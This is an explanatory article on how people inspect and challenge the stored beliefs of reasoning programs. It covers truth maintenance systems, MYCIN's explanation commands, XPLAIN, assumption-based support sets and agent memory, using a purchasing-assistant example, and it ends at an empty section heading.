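# How people inspect, question and challenge the beliefs a machine maintains

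## What is a belief system that records its own reasons?

Some computer programs record the reasons for each statement they store and act on. A diagnostic program might store the conclusion that a pump has failed, along with the pressure reading and the rule about pumps that it used to reach that conclusion. A person can then look up what the program accepts, ask where a conclusion came from, and dispute the step that seems wrong. The best-known design is the truth maintenance system, or TMS, which Doyle (1977) described in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This component records the reasons for a program's beliefs and updates the beliefs when the reasons change. The idea matters again because many assistants built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) now carry a memory from one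 conversation to the next and act on what it contains.

A company might use a software assistant to prepare its purchases. When the assistant reports that an order to a certain supplier may be placed, the employee who must sign for it wants to know why the assistant concluded this and whether it is right. A list of the assistant's reasons explains the conclusion and leaves the employee with only a handful of things to check. The list alone can't establish that the conclusion is right, because a certificate could be forged or an inspector could visit the wrong factory without any entry in the program's store changing.

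### A small network of reasons

A belief here is a statement that a system stores or asserts and acts on. The term does not imply that the system has a mind. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, considered "belief" more accurate than "knowledge" because no such program can guarantee that anything it stores is true. Doyle later treated even "belief" as a convenient label, since the same kind of record can trace any information that a program computed from other information.

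A justification records that the system holds one belief because it holds, or does not hold, certain others. A system's beliefs and the justifications that link them make up its justification network. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) gives an ordinary justification two lists of beliefs. The justification is valid when every belief on the first list currently has support and every belief on the second lacks it. The system labels a belief IN if it has at least one valid justification and OUT if it has none.

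The purchasing assistant's network has eight beliefs.

| Belief | Must be IN | Must be OUT | Label at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate issued | nothing (premise) | nothing | IN |
| Inspection passed | nothing (premise) | nothing | IN |
| Funds available | nothing (premise) | nothing | IN |
| Certificate revoked | no justification yet | no justification yet | OUT |
| Manager's waiver | no justification yet | no justification yet | OUT |
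| Certificate valid | certificate issued | certificate revoked | IN |
| Supplier approved | certificate valid and inspection passed; or else manager's waiver | nothing | IN, by the certificate and the inspection |
| Order may be placed | supplier approved and funds available | nothing | IN |

Three of these are premises, beliefs the system accepts without further support. In Doyle's scheme, a premise has a justification with two empty lists, so no change elsewhere in the network can invalidate that justification.

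"Certificate valid" is an assumption, which the system accepts provisionally and may withdraw. The company has a copy of the certificate and has heard of no revocation, but it has no proof that none took place. Doyle used "assumption" for a belief like this one, whose support includes the absence of some other belief. Northwestern University's later lecture slides, *Truth Maintenance Systems* (2008), use the word for a statement that the program has switched on and can switch off again, whereas a premise stays IN permanently. Under that definition, a careful designer would also enter "funds available" as an assumption, because budgets run out.

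The system computes the labels from the premises upwards. It first marks the three premises IN. "Certificate revoked" and "manager's waiver" have no justification, so they are OUT. Because "certificate issued" is IN and "certificate revoked" is OUT, "certificate valid" becomes IN. "Certificate valid" and "inspection passed" then make "supplier approved" IN. The justification that relies on the waiver fails, but "supplier approved" needs only one valid justification. Finally, "supplier approved" and "funds available" make "order may be placed" IN, which completes the labelling.

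A TMS has to start from the premises because checking each belief separately fails when reasons run in a circle. Suppose the warehouse passes goods from approved suppliers without inspecting them, so the assistant records "supplier approved" as a reason for "inspection passed", which is no longer a premise. Each belief now has a justification that the other satisfies. Checking them separately would leave both IN even if nobody had ever inspected anything. Doyle gives an algebraic example. Given x + y = 4, the belief that x is 1 supports the belief that y is 3, and vice versa, so both can remain after the evidence that first supported either of them is gone. A TMS therefore accepts only well-founded support, meaning a chain of justifications that reaches back to the premises without passing through the belief it supports. Neither belief in the warehouse circle can get its first IN label under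 this rule.

The labels also differ from true and false. "Certificate revoked" is OUT because the system has no reason to believe it, though the certificate may in fact have been revoked. If the network also contained "certificate not revoked", the two could have any combination of labels. If one is IN and the other OUT, the system believes only the first. If both are OUT it believes neither, and if both are IN it holds a contradiction. Doyle reported that programmers who confused OUT with false produced a characteristic bug, a belief whose only justification was that it was itself OUT. Such a belief would have to be IN exactly when it is OUT, so no labelling can satisfy it.

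### The reasoner and the truth maintenance system

A program separate from the TMS works out that an approved supplier and sufficient funds permit an order. The literature calls this program the reasoner, the problem solver or the inference engine. It draws conclusions by applying rules to facts. It passes each conclusion to the TMS together with the beliefs it used, and the TMS stores the step and works out which labels change. Temple University's course notes, *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, list the exchanges between the two programs. The reasoner can create an entry for a sentence, add a justification, and read back an entry's justifications and consequences. It can also declare that certain sentences contradict each other, in which case the TMS alerts it if all of them become IN.

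McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, judged that separating the truth maintenance system (TMS) from the reasoner was the fruitful idea in Doyle's work, more than any particular algorithm. One module could do the same bookkeeping for many reasoners. McAllester reduced the connection between a simple TMS and its user to four operations, two of which return reasons. One gives the statements behind a conclusion, and the other gives the general constraints that link them.

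Because of this separation, anyone who later relies on the record can't be sure that it gives the reasoner's actual grounds. The simplest kind of TMS has no access to the meaning of its sentences. The Temple notes point out that an entry for a statement and an entry for its denial are unrelated until some justification connects them. Shapiro adds that no logical principle ties a belief to its justifications in such a system; the TMS stores whatever the reasoner submits. If the purchasing assistant's reasoner had favoured the supplier for its low prices but submitted the certificate and the inspection as its grounds, the network would look the same as it does in the table.

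The company's policy is that a valid certificate and a passed inspection are enough for approval, but this policy is not one of the eight beliefs. It is only implicit in the justification for "supplier approved", so a manager who thinks the policy is too lax would find no belief to object to. Doyle's design allowed a rule to have its own entry, but Shapiro reports that systems of this type typically left the rule out of the justification. In the design described in *A Three Valued Truth Maintenance System* (McAllester, 1978), according to Shapiro, the rule becomes part of the stored justification. A designer can get much the same effect in the purchasing network by adding "approval policy in force" as a ninth belief and listing it among the reasons for "supplier approved".

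### What the first designers wanted it for

The immediate motivation for these systems was a problem in search. Suppose a program has accepted a hundred statements in order and the next one produces a contradiction. The older method, chronological backtracking, withdraws the hundredth statement and tries again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on, even if the third caused the contradiction. Shapiro traces the first idea behind truth maintenance to Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman's work on analyzing electronic circuits, published in 1977. Their program used recorded dependencies to trace a contradiction directly to the statements that had produced it. Doyle turned this record-keeping into a general service that other programs could use.

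Explanation was a stated purpose of these systems from the beginning. In the one-page summary of 1977, Doyle wrote that it was straightforward to query the stored record for the basic material of explanations. The 1978 memo names four applications: keeping a database consistent when some of its contents are assumptions, explaining actions and beliefs to a user, updating the derived parts of a model when something in the modelled world changes, and controlling what a problem solver does next. The abstract of Doyle's thesis, *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, lists consistency, savings in search, and automatic summaries of explanations. The abstract of *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* in the library record mentions explaining the actions of "responsible" programs (the quotation marks are Doyle's).

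Teaching materials gave explanation more prominence. The Northwestern slides list "identify responsibility for decisions" first among five reasons to use a TMS. They contrast an unexplained instruction to cut out a patient's heart with a recommendation of bypass surgery that includes the reasons for it. The Temple notes give the example of a stockbroker whom a program advises to invest millions of dollars. The stockbroker can hardly decide without knowing the reasons for the advice.

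Still, engineers seem to have treated explanation as a lesser concern. Most of Doyle's 1978 memo deals with assumptions, choices between alternatives and backtracking, and explanation gets a few sentences near the end. McAllester's 1990 survey discusses applications only under the heading of search. Shapiro notes that following long chains of justifications can be slow, which is partly why designers looked for alternatives, but that justifications stayed in use because they serve explanation so well. The early papers show that the record contains the right material for an answer. Whether such answers help people make better decisions has to be tested, and neither Doyle's summary nor the memo reports a trial with users.

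### Stores of belief today

Programs now keep beliefs in several forms. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys research on how systems should change their beliefs. It lists expert systems, ontologies and knowledge graphs among the stores that need methods for doing this. An expert system applies if-then rules to the facts of a case. An ontology defines the categories of a field and the relations between them, and a knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. The survey also lists corrections from users among the reasons a system has to revise its beliefs.

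Links in a knowledge graph record relations in the world, though they are easy to mistake for justifications. A link from a supplier to its certificate records that the supplier holds the certificate, not that the system approved the supplier because of it.

The newest stores are the long-term memories of language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as e-mail or a web browser. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe the main types: text records, indexes that retrieve passages of similar meaning, memories ordered by time, and graphs of related notes. They judge that these designs improve storage and retrieval but do little to address whether a memory remains valid after new evidence arrives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, write that existing systems "do not represent what a verdict rests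 on". Their example is structured like the purchasing network. A software library passes verification because a component it uses passed, and the component passed because its signing key was valid. A later notice revokes the key without mentioning the component or the library, so the old verdict on the library stays in memory.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday case. An assistant has stored that a user is free on Friday afternoon and that a review at three o'clock is therefore feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. A memory that corrects only the contradicted item removes the belief that the user is free but keeps the belief that the review is feasible. The remaining belief is stale, meaning that the system still treats it as current although something it depended on is no longer true.

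These three papers share a first author, and each proposes a remedy, so their authors had reason to stress the gap. But *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), which presents a different design, describes the field similarly, saying that existing approaches "treat memory as a database of facts". Some memory systems attach a confidence score to each belief, but a score is a poor substitute for a reason. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) notes that one such system cannot reconstruct why a score dropped. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) returns to Doyle for the remedy and argues that an agent's memory should keep the source, version and reason behind a claim. A few research systems already track such dependencies.

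Even a complete record in the memory would cover only part of what such an agent acts on. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may lie partly in its explicit memory, partly in retrieved text and accumulated summaries, and partly in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. A purchasing agent might treat certificates of a certain type as valid for three years because its training text suggested so. Its memory would then contain neither that belief nor a justification for it.

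### Seeing, asking and disputing

People see, ask about and dispute the beliefs in a store. They see a belief by reading it in a list or an answer. They ask about it by putting an explanation query to the record: why the system holds the belief, why it does not hold another, what would follow from a change, or what the smallest sets of assumptions are that would be enough to derive it. They dispute it by objecting that the belief is false, that a justification does not support its conclusion, or that a reason has too much weight.

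People can inspect a machine's beliefs if it keeps a plain list of statements. To question a belief, they also need its justifications. To challenge one, they need, in addition, a way to enter the objection and a procedure that updates whatever depended on that belief. When an agent's memory is made of separate sentences, someone can crudely dispute a belief by deleting its sentence, but the conclusions the agent drew from it remain. Some earlier systems gave people a more exact role. SNeBR, which Shapiro describes, traced a contradiction back to all the statements that might have caused it and left the user to choose among them, since the program had no good basis for picking one.

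People need different things from the record depending on their role. The employee who signs the purchase order is a user and may want only the top step, which is that the supplier has approval and the money is there. A procurement specialist is a domain expert and might know that the inspection covered the supplier's old plant, so it is worthless for goods from the new one. The specialist is objecting that a reason doesn't support its conclusion, a problem that no label in the network could have revealed. The developer who wrote the assistant's rules looks for faults in the network itself, such as a missing justification or the warehouse circle, and can usually change the rules, whereas the others can only object to them.

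An outside reviewer, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court, often arrives months later and wants to know what the system believed on the day of the order. The labels in a simple TMS show only what it believes now, and the Northwestern slides list the difficulty of comparing two states of the network as a drawback of the design. Once a notice has made "certificate revoked" IN, "order may be placed" goes OUT. Unless someone kept a dated record of the earlier labels, the reviewer cannot tell from the network whether the order had support when the employee signed it.

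## How does a system answer "why do you believe that?"

When the employee asks why the order may be placed, a program can assemble the answer from the stored justifications without any new reasoning. It starts at the belief in question and works backwards:

1. Look up the belief's label. If the belief is OUT, stop, because it has no support to report.
2. Find the justification that currently supports the belief.
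3. List everything this justification cites, both the beliefs that must be IN and those that must be OUT.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each cited belief that is IN, unless the trace has already covered it.
5. End a branch on reaching a premise or a belief that is OUT.

In the purchasing network, "order may be placed" rests on "supplier approved" and "funds available". "Funds available" is a premise, so that branch of the explanation ends there. "Supplier approved" rests on "certificate valid" and "inspection passed", which is also a premise. "Certificate valid" rests on "certificate issued", the last premise, and on the absence of "certificate revoked". The program can print the whole explanation together, or print one layer at a time so that the employee asks again only where something looks doubtful.

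The trace reaches every one of the eight beliefs except the manager's waiver. Even if a manager signed a waiver tomorrow, it would not appear in the answer. In the design Doyle described in 1978, the TMS assigns a belief one justification as its current support when the belief first gains support. It stores a second valid justification without replacing the first. The trace therefore gives one sufficient chain of reasons, though others may exist. An employee who then proved the certificate worthless might expect the approval to lapse, but the waiver would keep it IN.

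### Why the trace must avoid circles

Step 2 must use the justification that the TMS has marked as the current support, because another valid justification may be circular. In the warehouse circle, nobody inspects the goods, and "supplier approved" is the only justification for "inspection passed". If a manager signs a waiver, "supplier approved" becomes IN, which makes "inspection passed" IN. The other justification for approval, a valid certificate and a passed inspection, then becomes valid too.

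A tracing program that took the first valid justification it found could now explain the supplier's approval by citing a passed inspection, then explain the inspection by citing the approval. The employee would read about an inspection that nobody carried out and would never see the waiver, which is the only thing supporting either belief. A program that followed the marked support would trace the approval to the waiver and stop there.

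Doyle distinguished this kind of circle, in which every belief could consistently be OUT, from one in which at least one belief has to be IN. In the second kind, an assistant might use supplier A if it has no reason to use supplier B, and use B if it has no reason to use A. Either choice can be IN with the other OUT, and the TMS settles on one of these two labellings. If A is IN, the trace shows that the assistant chose A because it had no reason to choose B. This explanation isn't circular, since a belief that is OUT needs no support, but it doesn't show that the assistant would have chosen B for the equivalent reason if the program had happened to label B first.

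### MYCIN's two commands

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. It became the model for explanation in expert systems. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of the field, traced the standard method to MYCIN and found that commercial products still offered small variations on it.

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity. The conditions of those rules became subgoals, which it pursued through further rules or by asking the physician. As it worked, it built a "history tree", as Scott, Clancey and colleagues call it in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal and a record of how MYCIN tried to reach it, including the rules it tried, whether each succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule raised a subgoal,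 MYCIN added the subgoal below the goal that the rule served.

The command WHY moves up this tree. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN first restates the question as it has interpreted it, because "why" alone could mean several things. It then replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three conditions of the rule already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient caught the infection outside hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up another level, and MYCIN replies that it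 is seeking the category in order to find the organism's identity.

The command HOW moves down the chain of reasoning. The physician picks the condition about oxygen and asks how MYCIN established it. MYCIN identifies a rule that gave 0.8 for an organism that can grow with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. When the physician asks how MYCIN got the result of the staining test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered. This branch ends there because the result came from outside the program, much as a trace in the purchasing network ends at a premise.

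In MYCIN, only the HOW command corresponds to "why do you believe that?" A physician uses WHY to ask what purpose one of MYCIN's questions serves, and can do so before MYCIN has concluded anything.

MYCIN also combined reasons differently from Doyle's system. After another consultation, a physician asked how the program knew that an organism was *E. coli*. The answer listed the physician's own earlier statement, made with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules that had raised the running total to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. An explanation that gave only one of those rules would have misrepresented the conclusion, because no single line of reasoning was sufficient for the final figure. In the purchasing network, by contrast, one valid justification is enough to support a belief.

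The WHY and HOW commands handled only a small part of the questions people ask. Southwick reports that a researcher adapted a general scheme of 13 question categories to expert systems in 1986, and that the two commands covered at most three of them. For example, a physician could not use either command to ask which of two treatments was better.

### Shortening a long answer

A trace becomes hard to read when it runs through hundreds of beliefs. Doyle addressed this with a second form of justification, the conditional proof, which records that one belief follows from a chosen set of others. A designer can use it to choose which reasons appear in the short answer and leave the rest for a more detailed level of explanation.

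For the supplier's approval, the designer might choose "certificate issued" and "inspection passed". The TMS then adds a belief, the implication that the supplier has approval if the certificate was issued and the inspection passed. It also records a new justification for the approval, made up of the two chosen beliefs and the implication. The other beliefs used in the derivation now support the implication instead. Doyle wrote in the 1977 summary that results at one level of detail can then have reasons independent of results at lower levels. If the designer does this at every level, the explanation becomes a hierarchy that a reader can explore one level at a time.

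In this example, the absence of a revocation is the only support left for the implication. The short answer therefore leaves out the one assumption in the network, which is also the thing most likely to change without anyone at the company noticing. The TMS still tracks that assumption, so if a revocation notice arrives, the implication loses its support and the approval goes OUT. The labels stay correct, but an employee who reads only the short answer doesn't know there is anything to check.

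Other designers shortened explanations using rules of thumb. According to Southwick, TEIRESIAS, a program built around MYCIN, treated highly certain rules as common knowledge. It measured a rule's information as the negative logarithm of its certainty. With natural logarithms, a certainty of 1 scores 0, 0.8 scores about 0.22, and 0.1 scores about 2.3. The program left out rules that scored below a threshold the user set.

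A rule's certainty is a poor guide to whether a reader would accept it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, by Clancey, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether a patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the physician answered no. One rule concluded with certainty 1 that the patient was therefore not immunosuppressed, and another, also with certainty 1, that the patient had therefore not received corticosteroids, drugs that dampen the immune system. MYCIN never asked about the drugs directly, and it set aside a rule about the causes of meningitis in patients who take them. A physician who had answered the first question loosely would want to see these two steps, but a filter that hides the most certain steps would remove them first.

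BLAH, another system in Southwick's review, instead limited the depth of its explanations. It printed the reasons down to a chosen level and gave only the names of the goals at that level. In the purchasing network, the missing revocation is three levels below the order, so an answer two levels deep would omit it. BLAH also used a TMS to keep a model of what the user already believed, and left out whatever the user did not need to be told.

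A program could reduce the danger by printing every premise and assumption at the bottom of the trace, however many steps it hides in between. For the order, that would add only four items. But a list of starting points leaves out the step that leads from the inspection to the approval, and the procurement specialist needs that step to object that an inspection of the old plant doesn't justify approving goods from the new one.

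### Clancey's criticism of rule traces

Even a full trace leaves out why the rules are sound, as Clancey noticed when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show a student which rule MYCIN had applied but couldn't justify the rule, because nobody had stored the justification.

His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A physician who asks MYCIN why it ruled out tetracycline gets the patient's age and the rule. The program contains neither the biology nor the judgement that discoloured teeth are undesirable. The purchasing network has the same gap, since even a separate entry for the approval policy would not show why the company thinks a certificate and an inspection are enough.

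Clancey sorted the justifications missing from MYCIN's rules by kind. Some rules classify an organism by its properties, some apply a definition, and some state ordinary facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. He thought it was enough to justify these rules by saying which kind they are. Rules based on cause and effect need more justification, because their soundness depends on a process that the rules don't describe.

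A trace can also misrepresent the reasoning behind a rule. Clancey cites a rule with the conditions that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a printout lists it as though it were evidence. Certainty factors are also easy to misread, because they combine the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how much it matters to consider a disease when choosing treatment. A physician who says 0.4 is too high may therefore be disputing a probability, when the author was mainly concerned about missing something dangerous.

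The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when someone had entered it. So the true answer to "why did you ask about this first?" was often that its rule had a lower number. In other cases, a rule's author had put its conditions in a sensible order, such as establishing that the patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but had not recorded the reason for that order.

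Storing reasons for the rules raises the problem of where to stop. Each step in the tetracycline explanation has its own explanation, and the chain soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to a general pattern they already know. Most readers stop asking once they hear that tetracycline discolours teeth, because they already accept that doctors should avoid drugs with undesirable effects on the body.

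He tested the idea with a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection. In this story an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholics may draw organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their weakened defences make infection more likely. The reader had to know the rest, including that the organism normally lives in the mouth and throat.

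Satisfaction is a flawed standard because people can be satisfied by a false explanation. Clancey himself gives the example of medical students who learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, though it still works as a memory aid. A system that gives such reasons might teach the rule well but mislead anyone who wants to check it.

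Clancey considered whether MYCIN's rules should have been written in terms of causes, and thought this would make the system worse at diagnosis. A physician usually can't observe the route an organism took through the body, and often infers it from the diagnosis. Experts go straight from observations to likely causes, and return to the causal story when a finding is odd or when they want to check that a diagnosis fits. On this view, the system should store the reasons for a rule alongside the rule rather than replace the rule with them.

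### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the rules

Southwick built on Clancey's analysis and divided explanations of reasoning into three kinds. He illustrated them with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a stalled engine.

| Kind of explanation | What the car program might report | What it needs beyond its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The driver said the engine spluttered, and a rule links this to the filter | A record of the rules it used |
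| Strategic | It checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there | A stored plan for ordering its tasks |
| Deep | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor | A causal model of the engine |

NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, could explain its diagnostic strategy because it stored that strategy separately from its medical knowledge. If a physician asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, the system could reply that it was rounding out the diagnosis by looking at the patient's medical history.

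William Swartout's XPLAIN (1981) was designed to give deep explanations. As Southwick describes it, Swartout had XPLAIN write the program itself and record how it did so, instead of trying to add reasons to a finished program. A developer first supplies a domain model, which contains descriptive facts and causal relationships, and domain principles, which are general methods for getting something done. Each principle has a goal, a rationale that ties it to facts in the model, and a prototype method. A component called the Writer starts from the program's overall purpose and uses the principles and the model to split it into smaller and smaller goals, until it reaches steps that the computer can carry out. When a user asks for an explanation, XPLAIN draws on the record of this refinement and on the trace of what the finished program did.

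Suppose a developer built the purchasing assistant this way. The domain model might state that bad wiring causes fires and that inspecting a factory detects bad wiring in the goods made there. A principle might require a check for every serious hazard that an available test can detect. The Writer would derive from these the rule that approval requires a passed inspection. An employee who asked why the inspection mattered would learn that it detects bad wiring, which causes fires. The procurement specialist would also see that this reasoning applies only to goods made at the inspected factory, so an inspection of the old plant can't support approval of goods from the new one.

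XPLAIN's explanations are more likely to be the real reasons for a rule than explanations that someone adds later, because the principle and the facts produced the rule. Clancey's infection program restated rules that physicians had already written, and he reports that many of those physicians could not readily say why their rules were correct.

XPLAIN can explain a rule by a principle and a causal fact, but the explanation ends at the causal fact, which is there because a developer entered it. If the model is wrong about what an inspection detects, the explanation will be wrong too. Someone also has to write the model and the principles before XPLAIN can generate anything. Southwick observes that commercial expert-system tools were not designed to capture such knowledge, which is one reason they continued to offer traces.

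### Putting a stored derivation into words

A program has to present its reasons in a form people can read, and MYCIN did this with templates. Every rule was written using a library of 60 basic expressions, each with an English pattern whose blanks the program filled in. When a user asked how it knew something, MYCIN checked the history tree to determine whether the value came from a rule or from the physician, and used a different pattern for each case.

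A template produces stiff sentences, but it can contain only the programmer's words and the values in the record. Southwick also found that programmers' variable names turned up in explanations, bookkeeping rules appeared alongside medical ones, and the text became awkward when the reasoning was deeply nested. He expected systems to use separate text generators as they grew.

A language model can now turn the entries in the purchasing network into a fluent paragraph for the employee, but it can also introduce errors that a fixed template avoids. Because "certificate revoked" is OUT, a model might write that the certificate has not been revoked, which presents a lack of information as a fact. It might merge two steps and write that the supplier has approval because of its certificate, its inspection and the available funds, although the approval does not depend on the funds. Or it might add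 that the inspection confirmed that the wiring was safe, because such explanations are common in the text it learned from. If the network contains no belief about wiring, this claim resembles one of XPLAIN's deep explanations but played no part in the decision.

A reviewer can detect these errors by breaking the paragraph into separate claims and matching each one to a belief or justification in the stored derivation. An unmatched claim is an addition, and an assumption in the derivation that the paragraph leaves out is an omission. The reviewer also has to check the strength of the wording, since the paragraph could use "probably" or "definitely" for the same entry. Counting each kind of error separately is more useful than a single accuracy score, because one missing assumption can matter more to the employee than several clumsy sentences. The comparison shows only whether the paragraph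 agrees with the derivation, which may not contain the reasoner's actual grounds.

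## How does it answer "why not?", "what if?" and "what rests on this?"

If the certificate fails, a manager's waiver can keep the order approved, but a trace that follows only one justification per belief may omit the waiver. To know in advance what would overturn the approval, the employee needs every set of starting points from which the program can derive it.

### Storing every support set

An assumption-based TMS, or ATMS, labels each belief with its support sets instead of IN or OUT. A support set is a minimal set of assumptions that, with the premises, is enough to derive the belief. De Kleer introduced the design in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) after finding earlier systems inadequate for work such as troubleshooting electronic circuits, where a program has to compare incompatible hypotheses.

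The purchasing network needs four assumptions: "certificate not revoked" (N), "inspection passed" (I), "funds available" (F) and "waiver granted" (M). I and F were premises in the earlier version, so they could not be questioned. N replaces the absence of a revocation, because the basic ATMS has no list of beliefs that must be OUT. M belongs in the network before a manager signs a waiver, because the program can work out what would follow from an assumption that nobody has yet accepted.

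| Belief | Support sets |
|---|---|
| Certificate issued | the empty set (it is a premise) |
| Certificate valid | {N} |
| Supplier approved | {N, I} and {M} |
| Order may be placed | {N, I, F} and {M, F} |

The program computes each row from the rows above it. For every justification, it merges one support set from each belief the justification cites, and does this for every combination. It then discards any set that contains another. "Supplier approved" has two support sets and "funds available" has only {F}, so the order also has two.

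De Kleer required a label to meet four conditions. Every listed set must support the belief, every consistent combination that supports it must contain a listed set, no listed set may contain another, and none may be contradictory. A short list can then represent many combinations. Four assumptions allow 16 combinations, of which five support the order, and the program can recognise those five by checking whether each combination contains {N, I, F} or {M, F}.

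This method also handles circular reasons. In the warehouse circle, neither the approval nor the inspection has a support set until something outside the circle supplies one. If the waiver gives the approval the set {M}, that set passes to the inspection and comes back to the approval as {N, M}. The program discards {N, M} because the approval already has the smaller set {M}.

The ATMS also keeps a list of conflicting sets of assumptions, which de Kleer called nogoods. Suppose company rules forbid one manager from both releasing the funds and signing the waiver, and a manager did both. The program records {M, F} as a conflicting set and deletes every support set that contains both, so the order keeps only {N, I, F}. "Supplier approved" keeps {M} and "funds available" keeps {F}, because neither relies on both assumptions. Doyle's design would have to withdraw one of the two assumptions to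 restore consistency. De Kleer thought this went too far, because a program should avoid conclusions that need both assumptions but can still reason from each separately.

### The smallest withdrawals that defeat a belief

If that conflict is set aside and all four assumptions are in force, defeating the order requires breaking both of its support sets, {M, F} and {N, I, F}. Withdrawing F is enough because it belongs to both. If F stays, the smallest withdrawals are M with N and M with I. Without the waiver, {N, I, F} would be the only support set in force, and withdrawing any one of its members would be enough.

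The general rule for removing a belief, which Shapiro states for the ATMS, is to remove at least one assumption from each of its support sets. The removed assumptions form a hitting set, which is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. A hitting set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. In a network like Doyle's, Shapiro's procedure is to find an assumption behind the belief, withdraw it, and repeat until the belief goes OUT. Someone following this procedure might withdraw N, discover that the waiver still supports the order, and then withdraw F. The order goes OUT, but so does "certificate valid", although withdrawing F alone would have been enough to remove the order.

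Engineers meet the same problem when they diagnose faults. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) describes a five-gate circuit that adds three binary digits. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but it gives a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0. The sum digit would be right if gates X1 and X2 both worked, so at least one of them is faulty. Likewise, the carry would be right if X1, A2 and O1 all worked, so at least one of those is faulty. Reiter proved that the possible diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of such conflicts. Here they are X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1. The purchase order example has the same pattern, with F in the place of X1.

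The smallest withdrawals show where an objection would succeed if it were true. Withdrawing F is the shortest way to defeat the order, for example, but the money may well be there. The employee still has to check, much as an engineer with three diagnoses has to measure something to find out which is right.

A list of minimal sets covers every way of defeating a belief only if withdrawing more beliefs never restores it. That holds in this version of the network because every justification depends on beliefs being present and none depends on a belief being absent. It would fail if the company gave provisional approval to any supplier with no inspection on file, because withdrawing I could then create a new reason for the order. De Kleer (1992), in *Characterizing diagnoses and systems*, pointed out a related problem in diagnosis, where adding more faulty components to a valid diagnosis doesn't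 always give another valid one.

### How the number of sets grows

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and even the number of minimal sets can grow quickly. Suppose an order needs ten documents, and the company accepts either the original or a certified copy of each. The network has 20 assumptions, but the order has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, support sets, one for each way of choosing between original and copy. It has just ten smallest withdrawals, each removing both versions of one document. Conversely, a belief with ten separate support sets of two assumptions each has 1,024 smallest withdrawals. A program that has to explain a belief may therefore do better to list either the support sets or the smallest withdrawals, whichever are fewer.

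De Kleer maintained that an ATMS could still handle a thousand assumptions. The program stores only the smallest sets of assumptions, and a small conflict rules out every larger combination that contains it. He also thought it was hard to construct a problem that would make the program go through all 2ⁿ combinations. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992) describes a program for interpreting signals whose first version followed de Kleer's design closely and "ran like a snail". Measurements showed that it spent most of its time on the dependency records, and the team had to simplify them. Mason warned that machinery built to find all solutions is inefficient when a program needs only one or a few, a drawback de Kleer had acknowledged.

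### Following the consequences of a failure

To answer "what rests on this?", a program runs the trace in the opposite direction. It goes from "inspection passed" to each justification that cites the inspection, then to the belief which that justification supports, and so on, reaching "supplier approved" and "order may be placed". Both beliefs could be affected if the inspection proved worthless, but whether either would still hold depends on what else supports it.

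| Assumption withdrawn | Beliefs that could be affected | Beliefs that fall if the waiver is in force | Beliefs that fall without a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | certificate valid, supplier approved, order | certificate valid | certificate valid, supplier approved, order |
| I | supplier approved, order | none | supplier approved, order |
| F | order | order | order |
| M | supplier approved, order | none | (nothing to withdraw) |

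An ATMS can fill in the last two columns directly, because a derived belief falls exactly when the withdrawal breaks every support set it has in force. A Doyle-style system has to relabel to find out. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, describes the first step of relabelling. The program collects what Beck calls the repercussions of a belief: everything whose current support mentions it, everything whose current support mentions those beliefs, and so on. Only these beliefs might change labels. If the waiver arrived when the supplier already had approval, it has no repercussions, because the approval's current support doesn't mention it.

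A forward query is useful before anyone raises an objection. A manager with one afternoon for checking could start with the funds, because the order has no alternative to them. A manager who only needed to check the approval could skip the funds, because the approval doesn't depend on them.

### Changing an assumption to see what follows

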